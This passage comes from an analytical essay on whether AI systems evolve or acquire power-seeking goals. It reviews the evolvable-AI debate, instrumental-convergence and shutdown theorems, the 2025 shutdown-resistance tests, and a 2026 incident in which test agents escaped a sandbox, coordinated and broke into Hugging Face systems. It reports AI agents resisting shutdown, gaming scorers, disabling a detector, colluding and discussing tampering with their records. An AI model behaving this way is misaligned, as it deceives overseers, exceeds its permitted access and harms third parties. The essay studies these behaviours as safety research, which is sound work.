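The length of a round matters just as much. If each round is a new generation of commercial models, released every three months, then 97 rounds take about 24 years and developers have plenty of time to react. If a program copies itself once an hour, 97 rounds take about four days. Hendrycks likewise argues that evolution depends on the number of generations rather than the time they take. But his estimate that millions or billions of AI generations could pass within a human lifetime only makes sense if machines do the copying, because AI companies spend months on each model.

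The calculation also assumes that the catch rate stays the same in every round. In real evolution it may fall, because variants that are harder to catch leave more copies.

### What evolved in Tierra and Avida

Researchers have watched this happen in digital evolution experiments, where small programs copy themselves inside a simulated computer. The biologist Thomas Ray built one of the first, Tierra, around 1990. He started with a single program, 80 instructions long, that did nothing except copy itself. The simulation introduced random errors, and when its memory filled up it deleted programs to make room, mostly old or faulty ones. Programs 45 instructions long soon appeared. Ray called them parasites because they lacked the instructions for copying and ran those of their neighbours. Programs that resisted the parasites evolved next, followed by programs that exploited the parasites.

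Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, agrees that digital evolution can produce selfish replicators, parasitism and deception. Parasites evolved in Tierra, a digital evolution experiment, although nobody wrote one and none of the programs was intelligent, so blind selection alone can produce behaviour that benefits one program at another's expense. But Tierra's programs reproduced without anyone choosing among them, whereas companies choose among their AI systems.

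A later experiment is harder to dismiss, because a person did intervene. Charles Ofria wanted to stop the digital organisms in Avida, a similar system he had helped create, from evolving to copy themselves faster. Whenever a mutation occurred, the system paused, measured the mutant's copying speed in a separate test environment, and deleted the mutant if it was faster than its parent. Copying speeds held steady at first, then began to rise again. According to *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2020), the test environment always supplied the same inputs, and the organisms had evolved to stop copying themselves when they received them, so they appeared dead in the test but copied themselves quickly outside it.

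Ofria then made the inputs in the test as random as those outside. This helped, but organisms evolved to perform the speed-boosting tasks only some of the time. An organism that did so half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test, and could still copy itself faster if it passed. Ofria finally succeeded by dropping the separate test and tracking how fast organisms copied themselves in the main environment. He deleted any that were about to outpace their ancestors.

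The experiment weakens one of Boudry and Friederich's arguments. They said it is close to circular to object that an AI might hide its selfishness from the people selecting it, since the AI would already have to be selfish to have something to hide. They also knew of no compelling reason to expect deception to build up gradually over many generations without the designers noticing. Ofria's organisms had no motives to hide, but the mutants that happened to behave differently in the test were the ones that survived it. This produced something that works like deception, although Ofria did eventually notice.

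How far this applies to AI products is less clear. The organisms copied themselves and mutated at random over many generations, and Ofria only decided which ones to delete, whereas AI companies decide which models to build. But companies also choose models partly by test results, so the same weakness can appear if they reuse the same test over many rounds.

### The dispute over evolvable AI

In April 2026, Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry published *Evolvable AI* in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS), warning of AI systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can evolve. Müller studies the evolution of viruses, Steels founded an AI laboratory in Brussels, and Szathmáry is a theoretical biologist. They distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection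 arises in an open environment without anyone directing it. This is almost the same distinction that Boudry and Friederich drew between domesticated and feral AI, but the two groups disagree about how stable the breeder scenario is.

Müller and his co-authors think that AI research is gradually moving towards an ecosystem. Their most striking example is the Darwin Gödel Machine, which keeps an archive of coding agents. It picks an agent, uses a language model to write a modified version, and tests the result. The agents improve at coding, and so at modifying themselves. Boudry replies that this is still breeding, because people chose the coding tests that decide which agents have offspring. He is right, but breeding can also go wrong. The system's developers reported that in one run meant to reduce made-up results, an agent got a perfect score by disabling the means of detecting them.

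Müller and colleagues also question the comparison with farm animals. Farmers select cows for milk, which doesn't affect whether they can control the cows, whereas people will select AI for cognitive ability, and that could close the gap in ability that makes control possible. Boudry answers that developers have been making chess programs stronger for decades without making them any harder to control. This shows that a system can become more able without becoming less obedient, but a chess program can only choose moves. An agent with a command line has more ways to get out of control, and it can use more of them as it becomes more able.

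Müller and his co-authors also argue that nobody controls the breeding as a whole. Anyone can copy and modify a model whose weights are public. A company may select for docility, while the platforms that use its model select for engagement or the ability to evade filters, and hostile users select for the ability to attack. Boudry replies that domestication has always worked this way. Thousands of farmers and dog owners made their own choices, which produced many different breeds. He thinks AI is less likely to converge on one selfish type because so many breeders want different things.

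That depends on how much users' wishes differ. Dog owners wanted herders, hunters and lapdogs, but almost everyone who uses an AI agent wants it to finish the job without asking too many questions. If thousands of users share that preference, they can push agents in one direction without agreeing to. Boudry says the harm from hostile users comes from human intentions, not blind evolution. That settles who is to blame but doesn't make the software safer for other people.

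The two sides are closer on feral AI. Boudry thinks it plausible that some AI systems will eventually reproduce without supervision, either by accident or because somebody releases them. He also accepts a warning from Müller and colleagues that imperfect attempts to eradicate such systems would favour the strains best at surviving them, as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. But he denies that this would end in catastrophe. He argues that computer viruses and antivirus software have been in an arms race for decades, that parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction, and that obedient AI systems could help hunt down the feral ones.

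"Rarely" is little reassurance, since biologists blame one fungal disease for the loss of dozens of amphibian species. Today's computer viruses also do little to improve themselves, so their record is a limited guide to how AI might evolve. A reader of Boudry's essay made a better case for optimism by pointing out that feral dogs don't behave like wolves. They still wag their tails and are more likely to lick people than bite them, because they inherited the traits that earlier breeders selected. A feral AI would likewise start from a docile ancestor. How long it stayed docile would depend on how quickly it reproduced and whether docility put it at a disadvantage.

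PNAS published a condensed version of Boudry's criticism with a reply from the original trio, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026). In *Reply to Boudry*, they argue that breeding could fail even under full human control. Breeders of complex systems can judge them only by their behaviour, which limits the chance of finding rare failures. For example, if a system fails catastrophically once in a million uses, 10,000 independent trials have a 99% chance of missing the failure. In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry grants that this is a risk but repeats that breeders have always judged animals by their outward traits. However, a badly bred dog can do only limited damage.

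The most concrete new evidence that Müller and colleagues cite comes from two studies of self-copying. In one, AI systems replicated themselves without explicit prompting. In the other, models broke into other machines and copied themselves there. Müller and colleagues say that this is not yet a consequence of evolution, but that it makes an ecosystem scenario possible. Self-copying removes one obstacle to machines going feral, but heritable variation is still missing. Digital copying is nearly perfect, so a model that only duplicates its own weights produces a population of identical copies, with no differences for selection to act on.

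Variation could come from agents that rewrite their own instructions or pass on notes about what worked. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, an institute with which the trio has ties, evolvable AI could inherit acquired traits and improve itself by design, without waiting for useful mutations. That would make evolution faster, but also more directed. Boudry and Friederich had already noted that a very intelligent AI would probably plan its own development instead of leaving it to chance. They concede that such a machine might still be catastrophic, but not because of natural selection.

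The reply also appeals to the precautionary principle and to an "intuition", shared by Hendrycks and the trio, that calls for immediate regulation. An intuition shared by people who already agree is weak evidence. Boudry objects that excessive caution also does harm, citing opposition to nuclear power, which led to more deaths from fossil-fuel pollution. Yet he supports a ban on releasing self-replicating AI agents. Müller and his co-authors go further and want central human control over AI reproduction to be "absolute and complete", which is hard to imagine for models that anyone can already download.

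Neither side gives regulators a way to tell when breeding has turned into an ecosystem. Rana and Singh (2026) point this out in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* and propose an "evolvability risk assessment", which seems more useful than arguing over the word "feral". It would examine the whole system around a model, as well as the model's abilities, to see whether the conditions for evolution are present.

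### Whether training is a kind of selection

Selection might also happen during training, not only through the spread of whole AI systems. Boudry thinks this would not give a model any interests of its own. He quotes the engineer Eric Drexler, who writes that in machine learning "selection operates on parameters, architectures, and training procedures", and not on whole systems that face survival pressures. A moth's camouflage serves its genes because better-camouflaged moths leave more copies of them, whereas a language model that deceives a user does not usually leave more copies of itself. Drexler adds that many AI products are loose collections of models that developers use briefly and then discard, so there may be no lasting entity whose survival is at stake.

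This is a good reason not to expect training to create a survival instinct in the way evolution did. However, selection can sometimes act on whole instances. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) points out that a training loop can run many instances of the same model, carry those that earn rewards into the next round, and drop the rest. Something similar happens after release, when a customer gives the next job to the instance that completed the last one. These instances usually share the same weights, so dropping one is nothing like the extinction of a species, but the procedure still keeps or drops each instance because of what it did.

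The same paper describes how selection can depend less on human judgement than the people running it intend. Its central quantity is the reward frequency, which is how often an action earns a reward in a given situation. When people judge the actions, this frequency varies, because they may reward an action in one situation and object to it in another. In a sandbox, meaning an isolated test environment, an automatic scorer may check only whether the agent completed the task. The reward frequency for completing it is then 1 in every situation, including those in which a person would have wanted the agent to stop. This still counts as domestication because developers built the sandbox, but no person judges the individual actions.

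Selection also acts on traits within a model. *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns* (Betley, 2026) discusses a proposal that the computations influencing a model's actions can gain or lose influence during training. The arithmetic is much the same as for the selfish variant. Suppose a model confidently announces that everything works in 1% of its attempts at a coding task. Those attempts score 0.8 on average, and the others score 0.6. If training made each kind of attempt more common in proportion to its score, the announcement would appear in about 1.3% of attempts after one round and in more than half after 16. Real training procedures are more complicated, and the calculation leaves out why those attempts scored better. A habit can spread because it tends to accompany good work or because it fools the grader.

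Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, describes mathematically the training pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning (RL). The team checked this framework, called "Trait Selection Decomposition", against several training set-ups and models. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments. One such strategy is to work out what earns a reward and do that, which can help in every task, unlike a trick that works only with spreadsheets.

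An earlier mathematical model, in *Physics of RL*, gave a similar result. Even if reward-seeking reasoning is very rare at the start, sufficiently varied training can make it dominant. The rarer it is at first, the more varied the training must be, and this threshold is roughly a straight line on a log-log plot. This toy model shows how reward-seeking could emerge, but not that it does so in commercial systems.

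Evidence from real models is mixed. Apollo and OpenAI found that versions of one OpenAI model increasingly sided with the grader over users or developers as reinforcement learning went on. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) reports that the effect did not appear in Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after such training. This one result cannot overturn the earlier finding, since Olmo 3's training may have been shorter or less varied, but reinforcement learning evidently does not automatically produce reward-seeking.

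Even where it does emerge, reward-seeking gives a model a reason to please whoever does the scoring, not a wish to survive or dominate. Pleasing the scorer is safe only if it is the same as doing the job. Boudry's comparison with breeding fits here, because developers can also score the traits they want. OpenAI found that training a model on realistic scenarios that reward traits such as truthfulness and willingness to accept correction improved its behaviour on several other tests. Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, reproduced the core results on a small open model, GPT-OSS-20B. The improvement carried over to subjects outside the training, and the model was also more resistant to prompts telling it to play a hostile character. The effect was much weaker on other models. They suspect that their artificial training examples were not good enough for those models, and that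 the newer ones had less room to improve.

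## The argument that nobody would give a powerful machine a careless goal

People can shape what a machine does by choosing which traits to reward, but a machine that did exactly what its makers asked could still do great harm if they asked for the wrong thing, as in Bostrom's example of the paperclip machine. LeCun thinks it is absurd to suppose that people smart enough to build a superhuman machine would be foolish enough to give it a moronic goal with no safeguards. He said so in September 2019, when he shared *Don't Fear the Terminator* on Facebook and other well-known researchers argued with him and Zador in the comments. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces the exchange.

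### The robot that fetches coffee

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of a standard AI textbook, described a toy problem in which a robot is rewarded only for fetching coffee. A person has some chance, however small, of switching the robot off, and the robot has a button that disables that person. Russell said the robot will necessarily press the button, because it can't fetch coffee if it is switched off. It needs no hatred, desire for power or survival instinct to do so.

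Suppose delivering the coffee is worth 1, everything else is worth 0, and there is a 0.1 chance that a person will switch the robot off on the way. If the robot leaves the person alone, it delivers the coffee nine times out of ten, for an average value of 0.9. If it disables the person first, it always delivers the coffee, for a value of 1. A robot that picks the option with the highest average value will therefore disable the person, even though the gain is only 0.1.

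Zador objected that disabling people is risky because they may retaliate or build other robots to protect themselves. With the same numbers, he is right if the attack carries a 0.15 chance that the robot is switched off, because the attack is then worth only 0.85 and the robot does better by leaving the person alone. Zador added that an all-powerful robot would have endless other ways to survive, such as putting a force field around its off switch. Russell answered that he had defined the problem so that disabling the person was the best solution, and that a robot nobody can ever switch off is also something to avoid.

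Russell is right about his toy problem, which shows that a machine could resist being switched off without a built-in survival instinct. But Zador's objection matters for real machines. Whether a real machine has a reason to attack anyone depends on how much it would lose by attacking, and a weak machine among strong people would lose a lot.

### LeCun's first three replies

LeCun first replied that the robot has no reason to stay on once it has delivered the coffee, so people can then turn it off. This is correct for a single cup.

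A robot has more to gain from preventing shutdown when its job is long. If it has to bring coffee every morning for a year, and each morning there is a 0.1 chance that somebody switches it off for good before it delivers, then leaving people alone yields an average of 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9³⁶⁵, or about 9 cups. If it disables everyone who might switch it off, it delivers 365. The gain is about 356 cups, compared with a tenth of a cup when the job was to deliver only one. LeCun also argued that such indirect motives are much weaker than the goals people build in. In the one-cup case the motive is only a tenth as strong as the goal, but in the year-long case it accounts for almost the whole value of the job.

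His second reply was that "one would have to be unbelievably stupid" to give a superintelligent machine an open-ended objective without safeguards. One possible safeguard is a penalty for disabling people. If the penalty is above 0.1, disabling someone is worth less than 0.9 and the one-cup robot leaves people alone. For the year-long robot, the penalty must be above 356. LeCun compared leaving out such a penalty to building a car without brakes. The car would certainly kill people, but he saw no reason anyone would build it.

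A penalty works only for the acts it covers. Suppose the robot can hide the switch, which has the same effect as disabling the person but carries no penalty. Hiding it is worth 1, so the robot hides it. The designers can penalise that too, but then they have to think of the next way around the penalties. Richard Mallah, who also joined the debate, wrote that there are too many caveats to add each one to an objective. He thought people would also have strong financial reasons to sell AI before they had got it right. Francesca Rossi, an AI researcher at IBM, was more hopeful. She agreed that giving machines human values was still a research problem, but thought it odd to imagine that engineers would build a coffee robot capable of killing and not teach it that coffee isn't worth a life.

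LeCun's third reply admits that designers will miss things. They would be "rather incompetent", he wrote, not to have a way of adding new terms to the objective when a machine misbehaves. People already do this with one another through education and law, and he expects it to be much easier with machines because engineers can modify a machine's objective directly. (His remaining two replies were about the physical limits of machines and about building other machines to stop a rogue one.)

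But the machine may have a reason to resist the correction. If the designers change the coffee robot into a tea robot, it will stop fetching coffee, which is as bad for its current goal as being switched off. Philosophers disagree about how general this reason is. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025) argues that a rational agent need not preserve its goals, because an agent that has dropped a goal no longer has that goal to neglect. But the coffee robot compares its options before the change, while it still has the old goal, and the change looks bad for that goal.

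### Facebook's click-through objective

Both sides cited Facebook's past use of an algorithm that maximised click-throughs. An algorithm with that objective shows people whatever they are most likely to click on, which tends to favour sensational headlines. LeCun, who worked at Facebook, said the company had stopped maximising click-throughs several years earlier. About two years before the debate, it had also stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion. LeCun offered this as an example of people correcting an objective once its side effects became clear.

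Russell replied that this proved his point, because Facebook had stopped pursuing the objective after finding it was the wrong one. Facebook's platform was very powerful, though not very clever, because it reached billions of people for hours every day, and its engineers had still given it a bad goal. LeCun found the story unremarkable, noting that early jetliners lost their wings and early cars had no seat belts.

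The case counts against the claim that nobody would give a powerful machine a careless goal, because a large company with excellent engineers did. But it supports LeCun's third reply, because the company noticed and changed the goal. Facebook's algorithm could not stop the engineers from changing its goal. A machine that makes plans might be able to, so we can't infer from this case how well correction would work on one.

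LeCun thought both sides might accept that nobody can predict all the consequences of a fixed set of incentives, so people must be able to update a machine's objectives, and must do so when bad effects emerge. He thought they disagreed about the risk of accidentally building a machine with a bad objective that people couldn't change and enough power to threaten humanity. He wrote that such threats have to be "explicitly designed as such". Russell gave climate change as a counterexample. Nobody designed fossil fuel companies to endanger the world, but they pursued profit and outmanoeuvred the people who tried to stop them.

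Bengio summed up the dispute as a question of whether people can deal with the gap between what they value and what their machines pursue. He wasn't sure they could, though he thought it reasonable to expect them to learn. He suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9% probability of solving the problem, while Russell was not. He also asked how anyone could guarantee that no single person would act stupidly or greedily and release a dangerous AI.

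The claim that "nobody would be so stupid" becomes harder to believe as more people build powerful machines. If 1,000 developers each have a 99.9% chance of choosing a safe goal, and their mistakes are independent, the chance that all of them choose one is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. Most of the mistakes would presumably be small and easy to correct, but Bengio worried that as machines become more powerful, each mistake does more harm and leaves less time to react.

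LeCun also said in 2019 that essentially no AI system was autonomous, and that nobody had a good design for a machine that could invent new ways to reach an objective in the real world. That was fair at the time, but companies now sell such agents. If he is right to blame the Hugging Face break-in on badly designed test environments, then one of the most experienced AI companies made the mistake he had thought only a very stupid person would make, by giving capable agents a goal without adequate safeguards.

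### Reasons that apply to almost any goal

The coffee robot is an example of instrumental convergence, an idea that Bostrom and the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro developed. An instrumental goal is a goal an agent pursues because it helps achieve another goal, as people pursue money. Bostrom lists five that he thinks would help with a very wide range of final goals: staying in existence, keeping one's present goals, becoming more intelligent, developing better technology and acquiring resources. He infers that many different intelligent agents are likely to pursue them.

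That inference is weaker than it looks. In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Gallow points out that being a billionaire would help him achieve his ends, but he is not at all likely to try to become one, because trying would take too much time and would probably fail. Similarly, Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, says he could use more money but would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. Power can therefore be useful to a machine without the machine seeking it regardless of what it sacrifices. The coffee robot seeks power that way only because it values nothing except coffee.

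Alexander Turner, then a doctoral student at Oregon State University, wanted to replace such intuitions with proofs. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) studied agents that move between a finite number of states and receive a reward in each. They asked what the best behaviour looks like for most possible ways of assigning the rewards.

Suppose an agent can settle permanently in one of three states: the kitchen, the garden or being switched off. Rewards of 1, 2 and 3 can be assigned to these states in six different orders, and being switched off gets the highest reward in only two of them. In the other four, an agent that cares about its long-run average reward does best by avoiding shutdown. If there are 100 places to settle besides being switched off, shutdown is best in only 1 case out of 101. Nobody has given these agents a wish to survive. Avoiding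 shutdown is usually best for them because staying on leaves more outcomes open, and the best one is usually among those.

The paper proves a general version of this result and connects it to a definition of power as the ability to achieve a range of goals:

POWER(*s*, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V\*(*s*, γ) − R(*s*)]

Here V\* is the highest total reward the agent can get starting from state *s*, and R(*s*) is the reward for its current state, which it can no longer affect. The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count, and E means the average over possible reward functions. If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, being switched off has a power of 1/2, the average of one random draw. If the agent can either stay where it is or move to one other state and stay there, its current state has a power of 2/3, the average of the higher of two draws.

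The same reasoning applies to the video game Pac-Man. A player who dies is stuck in one final state, while a player who stays alive can reach thousands of others, so most reward functions favour staying alive, even those unrelated to the game's usual score.

Turner and colleagues say their theorems cover only optimal behaviour in finite environments where the agent can see everything relevant, while real agents are rarely optimal and seldom see everything. They conjecture, but do not prove, that such agents would accumulate resources at others' expense, and say they do not yet formally understand when seeking power in their sense would disempower anyone. They also concede that "AI designers usually try to specify a good reward function", although designers may find it hard to choose one that doesn't reward harmful power-seeking.

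In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli later extended the results to many agents that are not optimal, including some that learn. But Turner has become more critical of the first paper. He now thinks it was a mistake to treat reward as what a trained agent pursues. Reward shapes an agent's habits during training, but the agent need not pursue reward itself.

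### What random goals can show

Gallow reaches less alarming results from a similar starting point. He imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia, whose desires are a random sample of all possible desires, and asks which choices she would probably make. If she has only two options, each is equally likely to be the better one for her, whatever they are. If all she wants is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible, gathering resources or improving her own mind would only delay her.

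He did find three biases. One is that Sia is somewhat more likely to choose acts with predictable results. Another is that in many decisions she is more likely to keep her present desires than to change them. For example, she might be able to choose between two outcomes if she keeps her desires, but be committed to a third if she changes them. If each of the three is equally likely to be her favourite, she keeps her desires in two cases out of three. This supports the worry about LeCun's third reply, though she is far from certain to keep her desires.

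The third bias, which resembles Turner's result, is towards choices that lead to more choices later. But Gallow shows that keeping options open is not the same as staying alive. Suppose Sia can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and face the same choice again if she survives. All else being equal, random desires make her more likely to play, because only one plan starts with the safe option and more than one starts with playing. Gallow concludes that the convergence thesis contains "grains of truth" but is "mostly false", and that it does not show that building a superintelligence would lead to catastrophe by default.

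Thorstad objects to counting states. He imagines replacing the single switched-off state with a large network of harmless states called Dreamland, which the agent can never leave and where it does things like count sheep. With ten Dreamland states alongside the kitchen and the garden, the highest reward falls in Dreamland in 10 cases out of 12. By the same reasoning that predicted resistance to shutdown, most agents should now go to Dreamland. If they would, the danger is easy to fix. If a sensible agent would instead see that counting sheep is much like being switched off, then the number of states is a poor guide to what an agent would do.

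He also denies that we learn much about an agent by imagining its values swapped around. A man who helps an old woman across the street would have robbed her if the values he places on helping and robbing were swapped, but that doesn't mean he helped her by luck. His upbringing made him unlikely to have the swapped values, and training could do the same for a machine.

Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár have tried to extend the theorems to trained agents. They assume that a trained agent is equally likely to have learned any reward function that fits its training, regardless of how the function treats new situations. Thorstad (2026) replies in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that this assumption ignores how AI systems generalise. A model that has learned not to steal a garden snake is also unlikely to steal an albino one, even if no albino snake appeared in its training.

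I think these objections succeed against any attempt to derive catastrophe from mathematics alone. They are less useful for judging whether a machine might run amok on a smaller scale. Thorstad disputes the claim that many machines would seek enough power to disempower humanity permanently, but a machine can do serious harm with much less power. The theorems describe what to expect from a goal chosen without regard to these side effects, not from a carefully chosen one, so they don't help settle LeCun and Russell's disagreement about human competence.

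### Goals with conditions attached

In his essay on HAL for Human Progress, Boudry recommends giving machines goals that are conditional and limited in time. A machine would pursue a goal only while it was running, and always subject to further instructions. A chess program chooses moves that help it win, but it doesn't resist being unplugged just before checkmate, because its goal doesn't extend beyond the game. Boudry would also add a clause against resisting shutdown, under which "any such resistance will set your reward function to zero".

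That clause is a strong safeguard for short jobs, but for long jobs it works only if people almost always notice the resistance. Suppose they notice it with probability *q*. For the one-cup robot, resisting is then worth 1 − *q*, which is less than 0.9 if *q* is above 0.1. For the robot with a year of coffee to make, resisting is worth 365 × (1 − *q*), compared with about 9 for leaving people alone, so they have to catch it more than 97.5% of the time.

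Another approach is to give the robot credit for being switched off, but the credit must be exactly 1 for the robot to have no reason to interfere. If being switched off is worth 0.9, leaving the person alone is worth 0.99, less than the 1 the robot gets by disabling them. If being switched off is worth 1.1, the robot does best by getting somebody to switch it off. Thornley (2024), in *The Shutdown Problem*, proved related theorems showing that agents that meet some innocent-looking conditions will often try to prevent or cause their shutdown button being pressed, even when they must give something up to do so. Goldstein (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, accepts that a machine may seek its own shutdown and proposes giving machines that goal. Critics object that such a machine would have an incentive to manipulate people into shutting it down, a problem that Goldstein considers less serious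 than it sounds.

Thorstad thinks Thornley's result leaves out what a machine can learn from being asked to stop. He gives the example of his dog, which would like to eat something disgusting on the pavement but drops it when told to. If a person reaching for the switch convinces the coffee robot that there is a 20% chance that carrying on will do damage worth −10, then carrying on is worth 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 10, or −1.2, which is worse than the 0 it gets from being switched off. Russell favours a similar approach, in which machines remain uncertain about what people want. But such an approach works only if the robot counts the damage as a loss, so somebody must have given it goals beyond coffee.

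Thornley and others have since worked on something close to Boudry's condition. They train agents to have preferences only between outcomes in which they run for the same length of time, so that an agent tries to do well while it runs but doesn't try to run for longer. Thorstad describes tests in which such agents collected coins on a small grid. In one of his examples, the game lasts two steps unless the agent presses a button that adds three more. An ordinary agent presses the button when that leads to more coins, while one trained the new way chooses between the short and the long game at random.

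In those small worlds the agents learned the intended behaviour almost perfectly, but that behaviour means giving up coins they could have had. Thorstad shows that the loss can be arbitrarily large if the later coins are valuable enough. So engineers may be able to write a safer goal, but a company whose rivals use the ordinary kind has a reason not to adopt it.

### The shutdown tests of 2025

Palisade tested whether today's models behave like the coffee robot. According to Thorstad, Palisade asked thirteen leading models to solve a series of maths problems and told them partway through that requesting the next problem would shut them down. It counted a model as resisting if the model still managed to answer later problems. Without an instruction to allow the shutdown, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted 88% to 95% of the time. When the researchers told the models to allow it,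 the rate fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4.

Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* describes a similar test of the company's Gemini 2.5 Pro, with 1,000 runs for each wording. The researchers used a stricter measure than Palisade, counting anything other than immediate compliance as a failure, even if the model only looked around first or tried to hand in its answers early. The two columns below therefore show how each model responded to clearer instructions, but are not a fair comparison between the models.

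| What the instructions said about shutdown | Grok 4 resisted | Gemini 2.5 Pro did not comply at once |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing in advance | 88–95% (range for three models) | 93% |
| Allow it | 72% | 16% |
| Allow it even if it interferes with the task | 67% | – |
| It takes priority over all other instructions | 2% | 0% |

The DeepMind researchers concluded that ambiguous instructions explain the behaviour better than a survival drive. People had told the model both to finish the maths and to accept a shutdown that would stop it from finishing, without saying which mattered more. In the 16% of runs where Gemini failed to comply after a warning, its written reasoning always mentioned finishing the task or saving its progress. The researchers' clearest wording also explained how to comply, because the model had sometimes misunderstood what accepting the shutdown involved. With this wording,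 compliance stayed at 100% even when they told Gemini that they would wipe it and that a newer model would replace it. Given the same instructions, o3 and o4-mini each complied in all 500 runs.

The researchers cautioned that resistance might return in a modified test or in more runs. No failures in 1,000 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.3%. In a third of the runs where Gemini did not comply with the original instructions, its output raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the puzzle. This rose to 89% of the failures after a warning. The researchers thought the results pointed to a risk of accidents, in which neither the user nor the model intends any harm.

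This explanation involves no survival instinct, but Russell's robot didn't have one either. It avoided being switched off so it could fetch coffee, just as these models did so they could finish their maths. A commenter on the DeepMind post made this argument, adding that instructions can block one unwanted act at a time but won't cover all the others, much like a penalty that doesn't cover hiding the switch. One of the researchers answered that a model which protects its current task because shutdown would interrupt it need not have acquired a general tendency to preserve itself. This difference is real because resistance that only protects a task ends with the task, while a general tendency to self-preservation would continue.

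Thorstad adds that none of the models was doing anything dangerous when it resisted shutdown, that the tests used only one kind of task, and that Grok 4 accounted for most of the resistance that occurred despite an instruction to comply. The tests are poor evidence that a machine would resist shutdown to continue causing a catastrophe.

The results fit LeCun's first two replies surprisingly well. When the DeepMind researchers asked the models to shut down only after they had submitted their answers, all three complied every time, so the motive to resist ended with the task. A clear statement of priorities also worked as a safeguard, but the researchers arrived at it after seeing weaker ones fail. A sensible person might well have stopped at an instruction to allow the shutdown, which is already a safeguard, and Grok 4 still resisted in 72% of runs with that instruction.

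## The argument that machines have only the goals people give them

In the shutdown tests, the models that resisted were trying to finish maths problems that people had set them. Many sceptics think that machines in general have only the purposes people assign them, so if a machine does harm, somebody must have given it a bad instruction. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 is the hardest test of that argument so far, because OpenAI had told its agents what to achieve and ruled out other ways of achieving it.

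### What OpenAI asked for, and what it got

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well AI models can find and exploit weaknesses in software. An agent passes a task by using one particular weakness in a target program to obtain a secret text called a flag. Under the instructions, getting the flag any other way counted as failure. OpenAI ran the test in a sandbox without internet access. It also turned off the safeguards that normally stop its models from attacking computers, to measure everything they could do.

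From July 8, agents got around the restrictions and reached the internet, and between July 11 and 13 they broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on July 19 and disclosed the incident on July 21. In that first statement, OpenAI (2026) described the models as "hyperfocused" on solving the test and said they had gone to extreme lengths for "a rather narrow testing goal".

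Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, later spent six days at OpenAI going through about 1,300 of the agents' records. They report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) that the agents attacked Hugging Face mostly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it, though the agents had seemed simply to want to steal the answers. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task without doing the task, but they expected the scorer to check how they had got it. The scorer made no such check.

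OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined the attack. Their written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task.

Many of the agents had tasks that may have been impossible, which would have left them able only to fail or cheat. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI says that 198 of the test's 898 tasks have never been solved by any model. Those tasks make up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one.

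### The case that the agents were only obeying

LeCun concluded that the agents had done exactly what people asked of them. A critic quoted by Platformer similarly argued that "the only intent comes from the prompt that starts the action."

Boudry gives the most careful version of this argument. He thinks the word "goal" covers two very different things. An evolved creature has drives that it can't set aside, that operate in every situation, and that belong to a self it has a deep urge to preserve. A digital system has narrow, short-sighted targets that depend on context, and it has no self. A fox is hungry wherever it goes, whereas a navigation app stops directing you to the airport when you close it. Boudry quotes the AI scholar Jerry Kaplan, who expects that even a superintelligent machine would just "sit there waiting for some input from us". Boudry also thinks language models produce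 only the appearance of deception, just as a chatbot that professes undying love produces only the appearance of romance.

Much of this fits the July agents. Everything they did goes back to a test that people had set them. When they discussed tampering with the records of their own actions, the reasoning that Wijk and colleagues saw was always about fooling the automatic scorer, never about hiding from people. Their behaviour also depended heavily on context, unlike an animal's hunger, which new instructions would barely change. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that models could become more than 100 times less likely to break into systems outside the task when they ran with the software and standing instructions of its commercial products.

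But Boudry also writes that such systems want nothing beyond what people have programmed into them, which is hard to reconcile with what happened. People had written down a goal and a restriction, and the agents pursued the goal of passing but worked around the restriction. Kaplan's point that a machine waits for input offers little reassurance here either, since OpenAI had given tens of thousands of agents an input, and some had a large enough budget to run for days.

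Some of the agents' instructions came from other agents rather than from people. One agent coordinated hundreds of others and, while active, sent roughly a tenth of all the assignments that agents gave one another. Wijk and colleagues think the recipients may have taken these messages for instructions. A sceptic can correctly reply that the coordinating agent got its own goal from OpenAI, so the chain of instructions still began with people. But nobody at OpenAI had chosen what the agents further down were working on.

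In Platformer, Casey Newton answers the critics by arguing that a company can be responsible for its models without fully controlling them. He accepts that talk of a model's intentions can excuse the people who built it. But a company whose servers are under attack has to defend them whether or not the attacker has intentions.

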